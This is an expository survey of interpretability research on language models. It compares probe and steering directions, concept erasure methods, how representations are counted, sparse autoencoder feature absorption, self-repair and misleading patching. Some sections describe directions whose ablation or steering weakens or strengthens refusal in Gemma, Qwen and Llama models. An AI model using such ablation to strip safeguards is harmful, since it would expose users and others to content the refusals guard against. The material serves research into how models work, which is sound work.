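Shafran and Geva measured these factors in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral) for 50 concepts, including expressions of trust and geographic locations. Another language model completed 304 sentence openings, once neutrally and once for each concept. They defined a concept's tokens as those that appeared in the concept's completions used for training but never in the neutral ones.

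To see how many directions matter to the output, researchers measured how unevenly capacity is spread over activation space. Their measure, the effective number of directions, would be 30 if 30 perpendicular directions affected the output equally and the rest had no effect. The median was 23.3 in Qwen, 24.8 in Gemma, 30.1 in Mistral and 47.2 in Llama, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the dimensions. The number was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and rose to between 37 and 97 in late ones.

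A probe searches thousands of dimensions for a separating direction, and its training doesn't favour the few dozen that affect the output. Probe directions had only 37.6% more capacity than random ones, and difference-in-means directions had 90.4% more. If sensitivity were spread evenly over 1% of the dimensions, a direction lying entirely within them would have about ten times the capacity of a random one. But the sensitive directions change with the context, so no fixed direction could have this much capacity in every context. This also means that a direction with no effect on the output for one set of prompts may affect it for another.

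Context also limits which words steering can promote. At strengths that kept the text fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most probable 2.5% of the model's vocabulary. Random directions showed the same pattern, so the limit comes mainly from the context. The limit is loose, since 2.5% of Llama's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens, far more than would fit naturally at most points in a sentence.

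Alignment varied the most. Shafran and Geva computed the direction that would best promote a concept in each of several contexts. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly perpendicular. In later layers of most models, their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. When the best direction for one context was used in another, it achieved at most 40% of the best alignment available there.

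*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* found a similar dependence on the individual question. The researchers had models reason step by step, patched each activation into a prompt asking for an immediate answer, and noted which patches led to the correct answer. For each question, they then built a direction by subtracting half the average unsuccessful activation from the average successful one. Rotating the prompt's last activation onto this direction raised Llama's accuracy across 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it wrote out its reasoning. Averaging the directions over a task removed the whole gain. But the researchers needed the correct answers to sort the activations, so each direction may encode the answer to its own question. That would also explain why averaging removes the gain.

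Shafran and Geva tested the factors together by steering the four models on 16,000 passages of web text and comparing cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity alone reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness alone reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering towards a concept suppressed its words. This pattern follows from the algebra for very small steps. The experiment shows that it also holds for steps large enough for steering, even though a transformer's response is not linear.

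As a stronger test of the explanation, Shafran and Geva used it to try to improve steering. For each concept, they found the 128 directions with the highest average capacity and trained a "causal probe" that could use only those. Its median accuracy at detecting concepts was 90.4%, against 93.8% for an ordinary probe, but it steered much better. The median improvement over the ordinary probe, on a score combining fluency with expression of the concept, was 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. They chose the best steering strength separately for each kind of probe, so the ordinary probe didn't do worse merely because its steps were too short. A good part of an ordinary probe's accuracy therefore comes from directions that contribute little to steering. The causal probe is less impressive as a practical tool, since it often did no better than the difference in means.

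The measure has limits that matter for judging whether a representation is used:

- It is an approximation for small steps. Even in the three-token example, it gives 0.080 where the exact answer is 0.091, and a real model has many more nonlinear operations between the activation and the output.
- It equates a concept with a list of words. The list can include words that appeared in the concept's completions by chance, and it leaves out any that also appeared in a neutral one. A representation of a patient message as hazardous could change the advice a model gives without making the word "hazard" more likely.
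- It covers the current token and a few later ones, and it holds the text between them fixed. It therefore misses any effect that works by changing an early word and so sending the rest of the answer down another path.
- It gives the effect of a step that a researcher might take. Whether the model's activations normally vary along that direction is a separate question.

A low score shows that pushing in this direction does little to promote these words in this context, but some behaviour may still depend on the representation. J-lens vectors average similar slopes over many contexts to find directions with a consistent effect, which loses detail about any one context.

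### Comparing detection with steering

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of detection and steering. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. For detection, each method had to pick out text containing the concept. For steering, a language model judged whether the steered reply contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is zero if the reply fails completely on any of the three.

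| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 94.2% | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 94.0% | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 93.8% | 0.543 |
| Asking in the prompt | 92.9% | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 91.7% | 0.157 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 91.2% | 0.026 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 69.5% | 0.165 |

The top three methods are statistically indistinguishable at detection, but their steering scores differ more than fivefold. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to make the model produce text containing it. Its results show that one direction can do both fairly well if it is trained for both. The vector trained only to steer was the worst at steering, so training a direction to affect the output does not guarantee that it will do so effectively.

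The sparse autoencoder results show most directly that better detection doesn't guarantee better steering. Choosing features by how well they detected the concept raised detection from 69.5% to 91.7% but made steering slightly worse. A sparse autoencoder is also built with separate directions for reading and writing each feature. It uses one vector to measure how active the feature is and another to add the feature back into the activation. Wu and colleagues used the first for detection and the second for steering.

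*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) steered with the difference in means on 36 datasets and measured the gap between the two classes along that direction, relative to their spread. Steering worked better on datasets with a larger gap. This is compatible with the *AXBENCH* findings, because a concept that separates more cleanly can tend to be easier to steer with a given method even if the direction that separates it best is not the one that steers it best.

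*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of correcting for noise. The researchers gave models one instruction in the system prompt, where developers set rules, and an incompatible one in the user's message. For example, the developer might require JSON, a data format, while the user asked for plain prose. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in 10% of conflicts. The researchers used three kinds of direction to predict, from the last activation before the reply, which instruction the model would follow.

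The difference in means reached 81% balanced accuracy, and an ordinary probe reached 92%. The best direction, at 97%, was the difference in means multiplied by the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix, which generalizes the subtraction in the two-coordinate example. This direction was almost perpendicular to the uncorrected difference in means, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02 across layers. A classifier given only the identity of the conflict, the wording of the prompts and which side had which instruction was right 80% of the time, so the activations added at most 17 points.

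The steering experiment used four of the conflicts. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of coherent replies. Steering along the noise-corrected direction, which separated the cases best, raised this to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four probes, each trained on one conflict, raised it to 53.0%. At a strength where the average reached 39.5%, the individual probes reached only 11% to 26%.

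Averaging may help because it cancels what is specific to each conflict, but the experiment doesn't establish this. It also left out the uncorrected difference in means, the most natural estimate of the writing direction. The steering evidence comes from one model, and even the best direction failed in two of the eight arrangements tested.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 real things and 50 invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 on, a probe separated the two perfectly. The difference in means did too, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. One sparse autoencoder feature responded to 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it did not change how often the model refused.

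Galeone and colleagues also built a refusal direction from the model's output weights, by averaging the vectors for words such as "No" and "cannot" and subtracting those for words such as "Yes". They built a detection direction in the same way from cautious and confident opening words, and its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.12. The similarity stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, which they take to be a reliable sign of the gap between detection and control.

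The words shared by the two lists could account for this cosine similarity on their own. Both directions promote "I" and penalise "The", but they differ on "It", which one promotes and the other penalises. If the vectors for different words were unrelated and equally long, the shared words alone would give a cosine similarity of 0.11.

Galeone and colleagues also rotated the detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction. On new questions, the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. This test did not include the unrotated direction, so the rotation may not have caused the increase. In an earlier, smaller trial with 20 invented names, the unrotated direction had raised refusals from 60% to 85%, and every angle from 0° to 90° gave between 80% and 90%.

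The angle between two directions was a poor guide to steering. Galeone and colleagues found a direction that detected whether Gemma would wrap JSON in unwanted formatting marks, and adding it removed the marks every time. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the difference in means for the same behaviour. They conclude that the useful test is whether a direction that controls a behaviour can also detect it. The formatting direction detected its behaviour almost perfectly, but the refusal direction separated invented from real names with an AUROC of only about 70%.

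### Why training leaves unused information in place

Training changes a language model's weights to improve its predictions, so it creates no pressure to remove information that makes no prediction worse. Since layers only add to the residual stream, a layer could delete something only by learning to write its exact opposite.

Some of what a probe finds is a by-product that is only correlated with the concept. In the model that Galeone and colleagues studied, the vector that represents a name before any layer has processed it tends to be shorter for unfamiliar names, and its length alone separated invented from real names with 83% accuracy. A classifier may therefore succeed even if the network has no representation of "this thing does not exist".

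*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) formally distinguishes a probe, which predicts the concept from the activation, from a description of what the network encodes, which must predict the activation from the concept. If one word of the input entirely determines an activation, a probe could still use that activation to predict the topic of the whole text, because words and topics are correlated. Editing the activation to change the probe's prediction would then alter the representation of that word, with effects that might have little to do with the topic.

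Other information seems unused because it matters only later in the text. Attention carries information to later token positions, so an activation can have little effect on the next word but a larger effect on a distant one. Using the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva added a direction for green at different positions and calculated the effect on the probability of "green" as the next word. The final position had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but the direction's alignment there was only 0.14. At the word "green", seven tokens earlier, the alignment was 0.88 and the predicted effect was 3.2 times as large as at the final position. Their formula includes later effects by adding up the effects on successive output tokens, whereas a test of only the word immediately after an intervention would miss them.

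Training can also suppress a concept in the output while leaving its representation intact. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a small network that compresses 16 features into 4 numbers and then reconstructs them. They gave two features, A and B, opposite directions and trained the network to stop outputting B. Because the two shared a line, no linear edit could delete B and fully preserve A. But the network sets negative outputs to zero, so training could suppress B by lowering a constant, called a bias, until B's score was rarely positive. When two features' directions lie on different lines, a linear edit can delete one and fully preserve the other, but it must amplify some activations by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the directions' cosine similarity. This is 2.3 when ρ is 0.9.

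After this training, B's output predicted whether B was present no better than chance, with an AUROC of 50.5%. Restoring the one bias to its earlier value raised the AUROC to 81.5%. The recovery was incomplete, since at a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the output detected 35.5% of the cases where B was present. As Samanta and colleagues point out, the information survived because the researchers had held constant the weights that create the representation.

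When those weights were allowed to change at the same rate as the others, the length of B's vector shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped. The AUROC of a linear probe on the four numbers fell from 86.7% to 51.1%. Training only the other 15 outputs could also weaken B, because B's signal interferes with theirs in the shared space. Training pushes the network to remove information that competes for space, although harmless information can persist. More flexible classifiers still detected traces of B.

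## When several directions count as several representations

A researcher who can read a concept along two directions may have found two representations, or one representation measured in two ways. The difference matters because, if there are two, one may be wrong while the other is right, or training may change only one of them. Researchers have relied on four kinds of evidence that representations are separate: low cosine similarity between the directions, decodability of the concept from each, different effects on the output, and independence under intervention.

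### One representation can pass most of the tests

In the earlier example with correlated noise (x₁ = c + n, x₂ = n), the writing direction (1, 0) and the probe direction (1, −1) were 45° apart, even though there was only one copy of c. If x₁ contained ten times as much of the noise as x₂, they would be 84° apart. The noise-corrected direction of Balp-Straffon and colleagues is an extreme case, almost perpendicular to the uncorrected one. A low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence for two representations. A high one doesn't rule them out either, because a network can hold copies of a concept at two token positions along the same direction.

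Being able to decode a concept from separate directions is no better evidence of several representations. In the example, ablating the direction (1, −1) leaves both coordinates equal to c/2 + n, and a new probe trained on them still predicts c correctly 69% of the time. So c can be decoded from two perpendicular directions even though the network wrote it only once.

Separate effects can also arise from one copy. Suppose one later component computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes x₁ − x₂. A step along (1, 1) changes only the sum, and a step along (1, −1) changes only the difference, so two behaviours respond to two different directions. Someone steering one of those behaviours needs to know which direction the component behind it depends on, and may not care how many copies there are.

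Whether two directions are independent under intervention depends on where one intervenes. Within a single layer, a researcher can always change the reading along one of two perpendicular directions without changing the reading along the other. Intervening earlier, on the components that write the concept, is more informative. In the one-copy example, blocking the components that write c removes c from every reading. In the toy model with two copies, blocking the components that write c into x₁ would leave the copy in x₂ intact if separate components write the two copies. The noun and verb encodings of number in BERT fall in between, because an error at the noun can spread to the verb.

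### Eight hundred directions that make a model write code

A 2024 experiment shows how misleading a count of directions can be. It used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model whose activations have 2,048 dimensions. The experimenter started with a vector that made the model answer in Python code when added at layer 8. They then trained new vectors one at a time to produce the same average activation at layer 16 as the original, keeping each one perpendicular to the original and to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code. Later ones mostly led to other behaviour, and after 1,558 the vectors shrank towards zero.

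This need not mean that the model has 800 representations of code. Suppose that only one direction, u, matters, and that any sufficiently long vector works if its cosine similarity with u is at least d. The squared cosines between u and a set of perpendicular vectors cannot add up to more than 1, by Pythagoras's theorem. If there are m such vectors, then

m × d² ≤ 1, so m ≤ 1/d²

With d = 0.3 there can be at most 11 vectors, but 800 vectors need a cosine with u of only about 0.035 each. A vector with a lower cosine has to be longer to push the activation equally far along u, and the new vectors were indeed longer, at about 20 units compared with 7 for the original.

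This explanation is incomplete. It implies that random vectors of the same length should make the model write code fairly often, because in 2,048 dimensions about one random vector in 18 has a cosine above 0.035 with any given direction. It also implies that an average of the steering vectors should work, since averaging preserves their push along u, but steering with the average of the first 20 produced an ordinary refusal. The model wrote code again when the experimenter scaled the average back up. The later layers must therefore respond to more than the distance moved along one line.

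In a follow-up test of those layers, another researcher added the different code vectors at layer 8 while the model processed a question about feeding a cat. By layer 16, the resulting activations were nearly parallel, while random vectors produced dissimilar ones. Training had forced the code vectors' effects to converge for the original prompt, but not for this one. The layers in between apparently turn many different changes into much the same state. This fits the idea that the vectors are different routes to one representation better than the idea that the model stores 800 copies of it.

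The number also looks like a product of the method. The experimenter ran the same search for vectors that made the model talk like an alien, and for vectors that made it pose science problems, and eventually judged that there were about 800 of each. If the count measured how richly the model represents a concept, there should have been many more vectors for code than for alien speech. Showing that any of the code vectors is a representation would require evidence that activations vary along it when the model writes code without steering.

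### Why erasure cannot count copies

Another way to count would be to remove one direction at a time until the concept is no longer decodable. Lasri and colleagues used this method, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), on BERT. In the one-copy example, INLP takes two rounds. It removes (1, −1), then (1, 1), which leaves nothing. It also takes two rounds in the toy model with two copies.

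Ablating the difference in means takes one round in both models. With two copies, the difference lies along (1, 1), and ablating it leaves a multiple of x₁ − x₂, in which c cancels, so both copies are erased. *LEACE* (2023) proves more generally that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. The "if" part holds because, when the averages are equal, any linear score also has the same average in every class. Under the usual training losses, variation around that average can only increase the expected loss.

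A layer's average activations for the two values of a two-valued concept differ by a single vector, no matter how many copies of the concept the layer contains. Removing that difference is enough to stop linear classifiers from detecting the concept, so the number of directions removed can't be used to count the copies.

The proof covers classifiers judged by a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC can still detect a signal when the two classes have equal averages. For example, suppose a score is always 0 in one class, while in the other it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest. Both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 90%. Nonlinear classifiers and the later layers of a network may detect still more.

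*LEACE* also introduces an erasure method of the same name, which changes activations as little as possible. For a two-valued concept it amounts to

h′ = h − (w·(h − μ) / w·δ) δ

Here δ is the difference in means, μ is the overall average activation, and w is a probe direction, obtained by multiplying δ by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. The method measures the concept along the probe direction w and subtracts it along the writing direction δ. In the one-copy example, this turns (c + n, n) into (n, n), removing only c. Ordinary ablation of the difference in means gives (0, n), which also removes the noise from the first coordinate. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ablating a steering direction is equivalent to LEACE when the activations have zero mean and equal variance in every direction.

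This also explains why two older methods, INLP and RLACE, can find directions for the same concept that have different effects when removed. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduced RLACE, which trains a classifier and an ablation against each other. The classifier learns to predict the concept from what the ablation leaves, and the ablation adjusts to make this as hard as possible. In an experiment on GPT-2 with sentences about men and women, removing one INLP direction lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 95% to 90% and hardly affected the text that GPT-2 wrote. Removing one RLACE direction lowered accuracy to about 50%, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she" about a man. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6.

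INLP and RLACE choose directions by different criteria, so INLP's result need not mean that gender has many representations, nor RLACE's that it has one. INLP removes the direction that best predicts the concept, which may be accurate because it cancels noise. RLACE removes the direction whose removal most hinders prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, the best direction to remove is the covariance between the activations and the concept, which for a two-valued concept is parallel to the difference in means. INLP generally chooses another direction, so it may remove more dimensions than necessary.

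### What amnesic probing found

The choice of erasure method has changed conclusions about what models use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT's final activations, then measured how well the model could still predict words. BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before removal. A probe identified the starts and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet removing this information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy. Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removal reduced word-prediction accuracy, though six is a small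 sample.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test on three of the properties. For each category, mean projection removes one direction, the difference between that category's average and the average of the rest.

| Property removed | Word accuracy after INLP | After as many random removals as INLP | After mean projection | After LEACE |
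|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

INLP applied more than 760 projections in a space of 768 dimensions. For two of the three properties, this lowered accuracy less than the same number of random removals did, so INLP's large effect is no evidence that BERT uses them. Mean projection and LEACE needed only 12 to 45 projections, and the same number of random removals lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The results from these more precise methods therefore show that BERT does use the properties, but the effects are roughly 4 to 29 points, compared with up to 85 for INLP.

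*LEACE* reports that the choice of eraser can also change where a property seems to matter. Erasing part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time had the greatest effect at layer 6 with INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, and at layer 11 with LEACE, which removed 17. This is a reason for caution about the BERT agreement study, although that study partly controls for general damage, since erasing the verb encoding at the noun did no harm.

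Erasing a concept at every layer is a more complete test of whether the model uses it. In LLaMA 7B, erasing part-of-speech information this way with LEACE raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure had no effect. An older method raised it to 3.24. The model depends on this information, but the experiment doesn't show how many copies of it the model uses.

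### Independent directions for refusal

The main test case for counting representations has become whether a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for directions that affect refusal. They found cones, which are regions spanned by several perpendicular directions where every positive combination of those directions also affects refusal. The cones had up to five dimensions, but the weakest directions in them became less effective as the cones gained dimensions.

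A cone can exist even if only one direction is effective, by the same argument as for the code vectors. Five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine similarity of 0.45 with one direction u, and every positive combination of them then has a cosine similarity of at least 0.45 with u. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore needed a stricter test.

They began with the difference in means and a second direction perpendicular to it. Ablating either one still weakened the other in later layers. This can happen because later layers compute new content from whatever remains after the ablation. The researchers therefore defined two directions as representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the activation's cosine similarity with the other at any layer they examine. In practice, independence is a matter of degree, because removing any component shortens the activation,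 which slightly raises its cosine similarity with everything else.

They found several directions that came close to meeting this definition and still affected refusal more than random vectors did, though the directions they found later had weaker effects. This is better evidence of several representations than the cones are, because if two directions were parts of one that later layers kept rewriting, ablating either would probably weaken the other. The researchers also found that ablating several independent directions together had a larger effect than ablating one, and concluded that the directions capture different aspects of refusal. This is weaker evidence, because removing several parts of a single direction would also have a larger effect than removing one.

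The search optimised the directions for both independence and effect, so the model may not use them in ordinary operation. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this worry by showing that changes to the input text could alter how strongly one of the directions appeared in the activations. But they had to optimise the text as well. The definition may also give an unwanted answer for concepts passed along in stages. It would class BERT's noun and verb encodings as dependent, even though intervening on each has different consequences.

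Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, started from ordinary prompts instead. They calculated a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions that lack necessary information. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals due to missing abilities or information formed another.

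A cosine of about 0.5 is less informative than it looks, because it may come from a shared starting point. Ten of the 11 directions start from the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two unrelated categories were as far from each other as from the harmless average, the three points would form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions would have a cosine of exactly 0.5. The clusters are better evidence, because a shared starting point does not explain why some categories lie closer together than others.

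Steering along any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The trade-off between the two was similar for every direction, which Joad and colleagues describe as a single control knob. But at the strength they report for Gemma, the model refused at least 92% of both kinds of request with every direction, so close to the maximum that differences between directions would be hard to see. They describe the same overall trade-off at lower strengths, though the non-safety directions took effect slightly more gradually. Ablation separated the categories more clearly, because removing a safety direction left a substantial share of the non-safety refusals in place.

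The directions differed most in their effect on how the model worded its refusals. Steering towards one category made it stress that it was not human, while steering towards another made it briefly express confusion. Similarly, many categories shared a core set of sparse autoencoder features, but a larger number of features were used by only one or a few categories. The number of representations to count therefore depends on the behaviour being explained. There is little reason to count more than one when explaining how often the model refuses, but there is reason to count several when explaining how it words the refusal. Neither study settles whether models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

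### How a sparse autoencoder can split one concept

A sparse autoencoder lists its features separately, so the features for a concept can be counted, but the count can depend on the size of the list, or dictionary, which the researcher chooses. A larger dictionary may replace a single "mathematics" feature with separate features for algebra and geometry. This is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they found separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and capital "L". They counted a split when adding a second feature to a classifier clearly improved its accuracy. Splits were more common in dictionaries that used fewer features at a time.

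Chanin and colleagues also found a less visible problem, which they named feature absorption. One feature in Gemma responded to most words starting with "s" but not to "short". A second feature responded to "short" and its variants. Ablating the second feature had by far the largest effect on whether the model could give the first letter of "short". After they removed the part of that feature lying along the "starts with s" probe direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

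The autoencoder had therefore divided a single "starts with s" direction between two features. The second feature's cosine similarity with the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Someone who ablated only the main feature and saw the model still spell "short" correctly might wrongly infer that the model had a second representation of the first letter.

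Absorption occurs because training penalises the total activity of the autoencoder's features. Suppose that "short" contains two perpendicular components of length 1, one for the word and one for "starts with s". Two separate features would have a total activity of 2. One feature pointing halfway between the components can reproduce both with an activity of √2, or about 1.41, so it incurs a smaller penalty. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder merged their directions.

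Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B. The rate rose when the dictionary was larger or used fewer features at a time, even though the model had not changed, so the number of features for a concept depends partly on the dictionary. A single feature is not necessarily a basic unit either. They cite work in which a second autoencoder, trained on the directions of the first, broke an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

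### Concepts that form a shape

Some concepts have several directions because their representation has more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another. They call a representation irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be reducible, since knowing a place's latitude may not help much in predicting its longitude. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other.

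On an ideal circle of months, neighbouring months are 30° apart, so January and April are 90° apart. The direction from the mean of all other months to the mean for January is therefore perpendicular to the corresponding direction for April. A researcher who probes for each month separately might report two unrelated representations, though both directions lie in the plane of the same circle. A sparse autoencoder may divide the circle into more pieces. Two features could represent the whole circle, but both would have to be active for most months. The pressure to keep few features active at once therefore favours many features that each cover part of the circle. Engels and colleagues recovered the circles by grouping features with similar directions.

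They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average, in case it held backup copies of the day. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems and 10 of the 144 month problems, about as many as guessing would. A network can have a well-organised representation but be unable to use it for a task that seems to need it.

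Ablating one direction removes only part of a circular representation. If a researcher removes the January direction from the ideal circle of months, January and July become indistinguishable, but April and October remain as far apart as before. The model could still use the circle's other dimension to tell April from October, so its ability to do so would not be evidence of a second representation of months.

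## How interventions can hide or invent a causal role

Even removing an entire representation can leave a model's behaviour intact because other components compensate, which hides the representation's causal role. Patching can instead invent a causal role, because patching along a direction can change the output even when that direction plays no part in the model's normal computation.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

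Researchers call this compensation self-repair. They first documented it in 2022 while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. An attention module has several attention heads, each moving different information. In this task, four heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name to ignore. Three "name mover" heads in later layers use that signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the last position. Eight backup heads do something similar, mostly when the name movers are removed.

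Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how the backups respond. In the intact model, the right name's logit is 2.57 higher than the wrong name's, and the backup heads directly contribute 0.57 of this gap. When the researchers ablated the name movers, the backups' contribution rose to 1.68 and the gap fell only to 2.29. Someone relying on this ablation alone would credit the name movers with just 0.28 of the original 2.57.

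The researchers then ablated the name movers while holding the backups at their values from the intact model, which prevented the backups from responding. The gap fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response accounts for part of the repair. That drop is only about half of what the backups had gained, probably because other components adjusted in turn.

*The Hydra Effect* reported similar behaviour in whole layers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from DeepMind as it recalled facts. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the logit of the model's top answer, and how much that logit fell when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with one from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large because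 an ablation also disrupts the layers that follow. In one example, after they ablated the attention module in layer 18, the one in layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention modules hardly changed.

The researchers had trained this model without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network during training. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout.

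Repair is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested each attention head in Pythia-1B on the 2% of a million tokens where that head had its largest direct effect. For many heads in the later layers, subsequent components compensated for the ablation, but the logits still changed by a small, noticeable amount. A small effect is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant, though an effect of exactly zero would be stronger evidence.

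### Compensation without a second representation

Self-repair can happen without another representation of the concept, when components that normally suppress an answer suppress it less after an intervention. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the names task to two heads that lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict. When the name movers are removed, these heads have less to suppress, so they lower the logit by less. McGrath and colleagues saw the same pattern in Chinchilla's later multilayer perceptrons.

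Normalisation can also compensate when a component's output is removed, because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it enters each module, which can amplify everything that remains. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling factors fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, so normalisation explains only a small part of their response. The backup heads may also use the same earlier signal as the name movers, which would make them a second route from one representation.

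Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on at all. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed these neurons' values by degrees, using a dose λ. At λ = 1 a neuron keeps its normal value, at λ = 0 it takes the midpoint between its values on a true statement and the matching false one, and at λ = −1 it takes the value from the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

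contribution = own + γλ

"Own" is the component's contribution at λ = 0, and γ is the slope. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the main signal weakens. These contributions changed steadily, whereas a backup that switched on only after a loss would stay flat and then rise. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well. Of 81 later components, 52 had clearly negative slopes and 16 had clearly positive ones. In the names task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

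The experiments cover few tasks, and other smooth curves might fit as well. Still, Gong and colleagues' results favour this view for the backup heads. They call these heads dormant, but the heads already contributed 0.57 before any ablation.

Different ablations also give different doses. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Setting it to 2 removes the difference. Setting it to 0, a common form of ablation, pushes the true statement's value past the false one's (a dose of −2) and exaggerates the false statement's existing signal (a dose of 2). Replacing the value with an average over many inputs comes closer to removing the signal, but the dose still varies between pairs of statements.

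### When later layers compute the concept again

An ablation can also fail because a later layer restores the erased information. Suppose a researcher erases grammatical number at the verb's position in layer 5. The noun's position still carries this information, so an attention head in layer 6 can copy it to the verb's position again. McGrath and colleagues raised a similar possibility for layer 20 in Chinchilla. Layer 20 might make up only for the ablated layer's contribution to the answer, or it might also recreate features that other layers need. They did not run the multiple ablations that would distinguish these two cases.

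The BERT agreement study gives indirect evidence that a model can recover a concept after it is erased, since erasing grammatical number removed it permanently at only some layers. A researcher can check for recovery by probing the later layers again after the ablation. If the concept is decodable there, the researcher can erase it at those layers too, or block the attention that brings it back. The model may not use the recovered information, so the probe alone does not show that recovery preserved the behaviour.

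### How patching can create an effect

A small example shows how patching can invent a causal role. Let an activation be (c, 0), where c is +1 or −1, and let the output equal the second coordinate, so the output is always 0. The first coordinate is "disconnected" because it carries c but does not affect the output, and the second is "dormant" because it determines the output but never varies.

Now take an input with c = +1, whose activation is (1, 0), and patch it along the direction (1, 1)/√2 using an input with c = −1, whose activation is (−1, 0):

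1. The difference between the two activations is (−2, 0).
2. The part of this difference that lies along (1, 1)/√2 is (−1, −1).
3. Adding that part to (1, 0) gives (0, −1).

The output changes from 0 to −1. It looks as though the researcher has found the direction through which c controls the output, but c had no influence on the output before the patch. Other patches between the same two inputs give different results:

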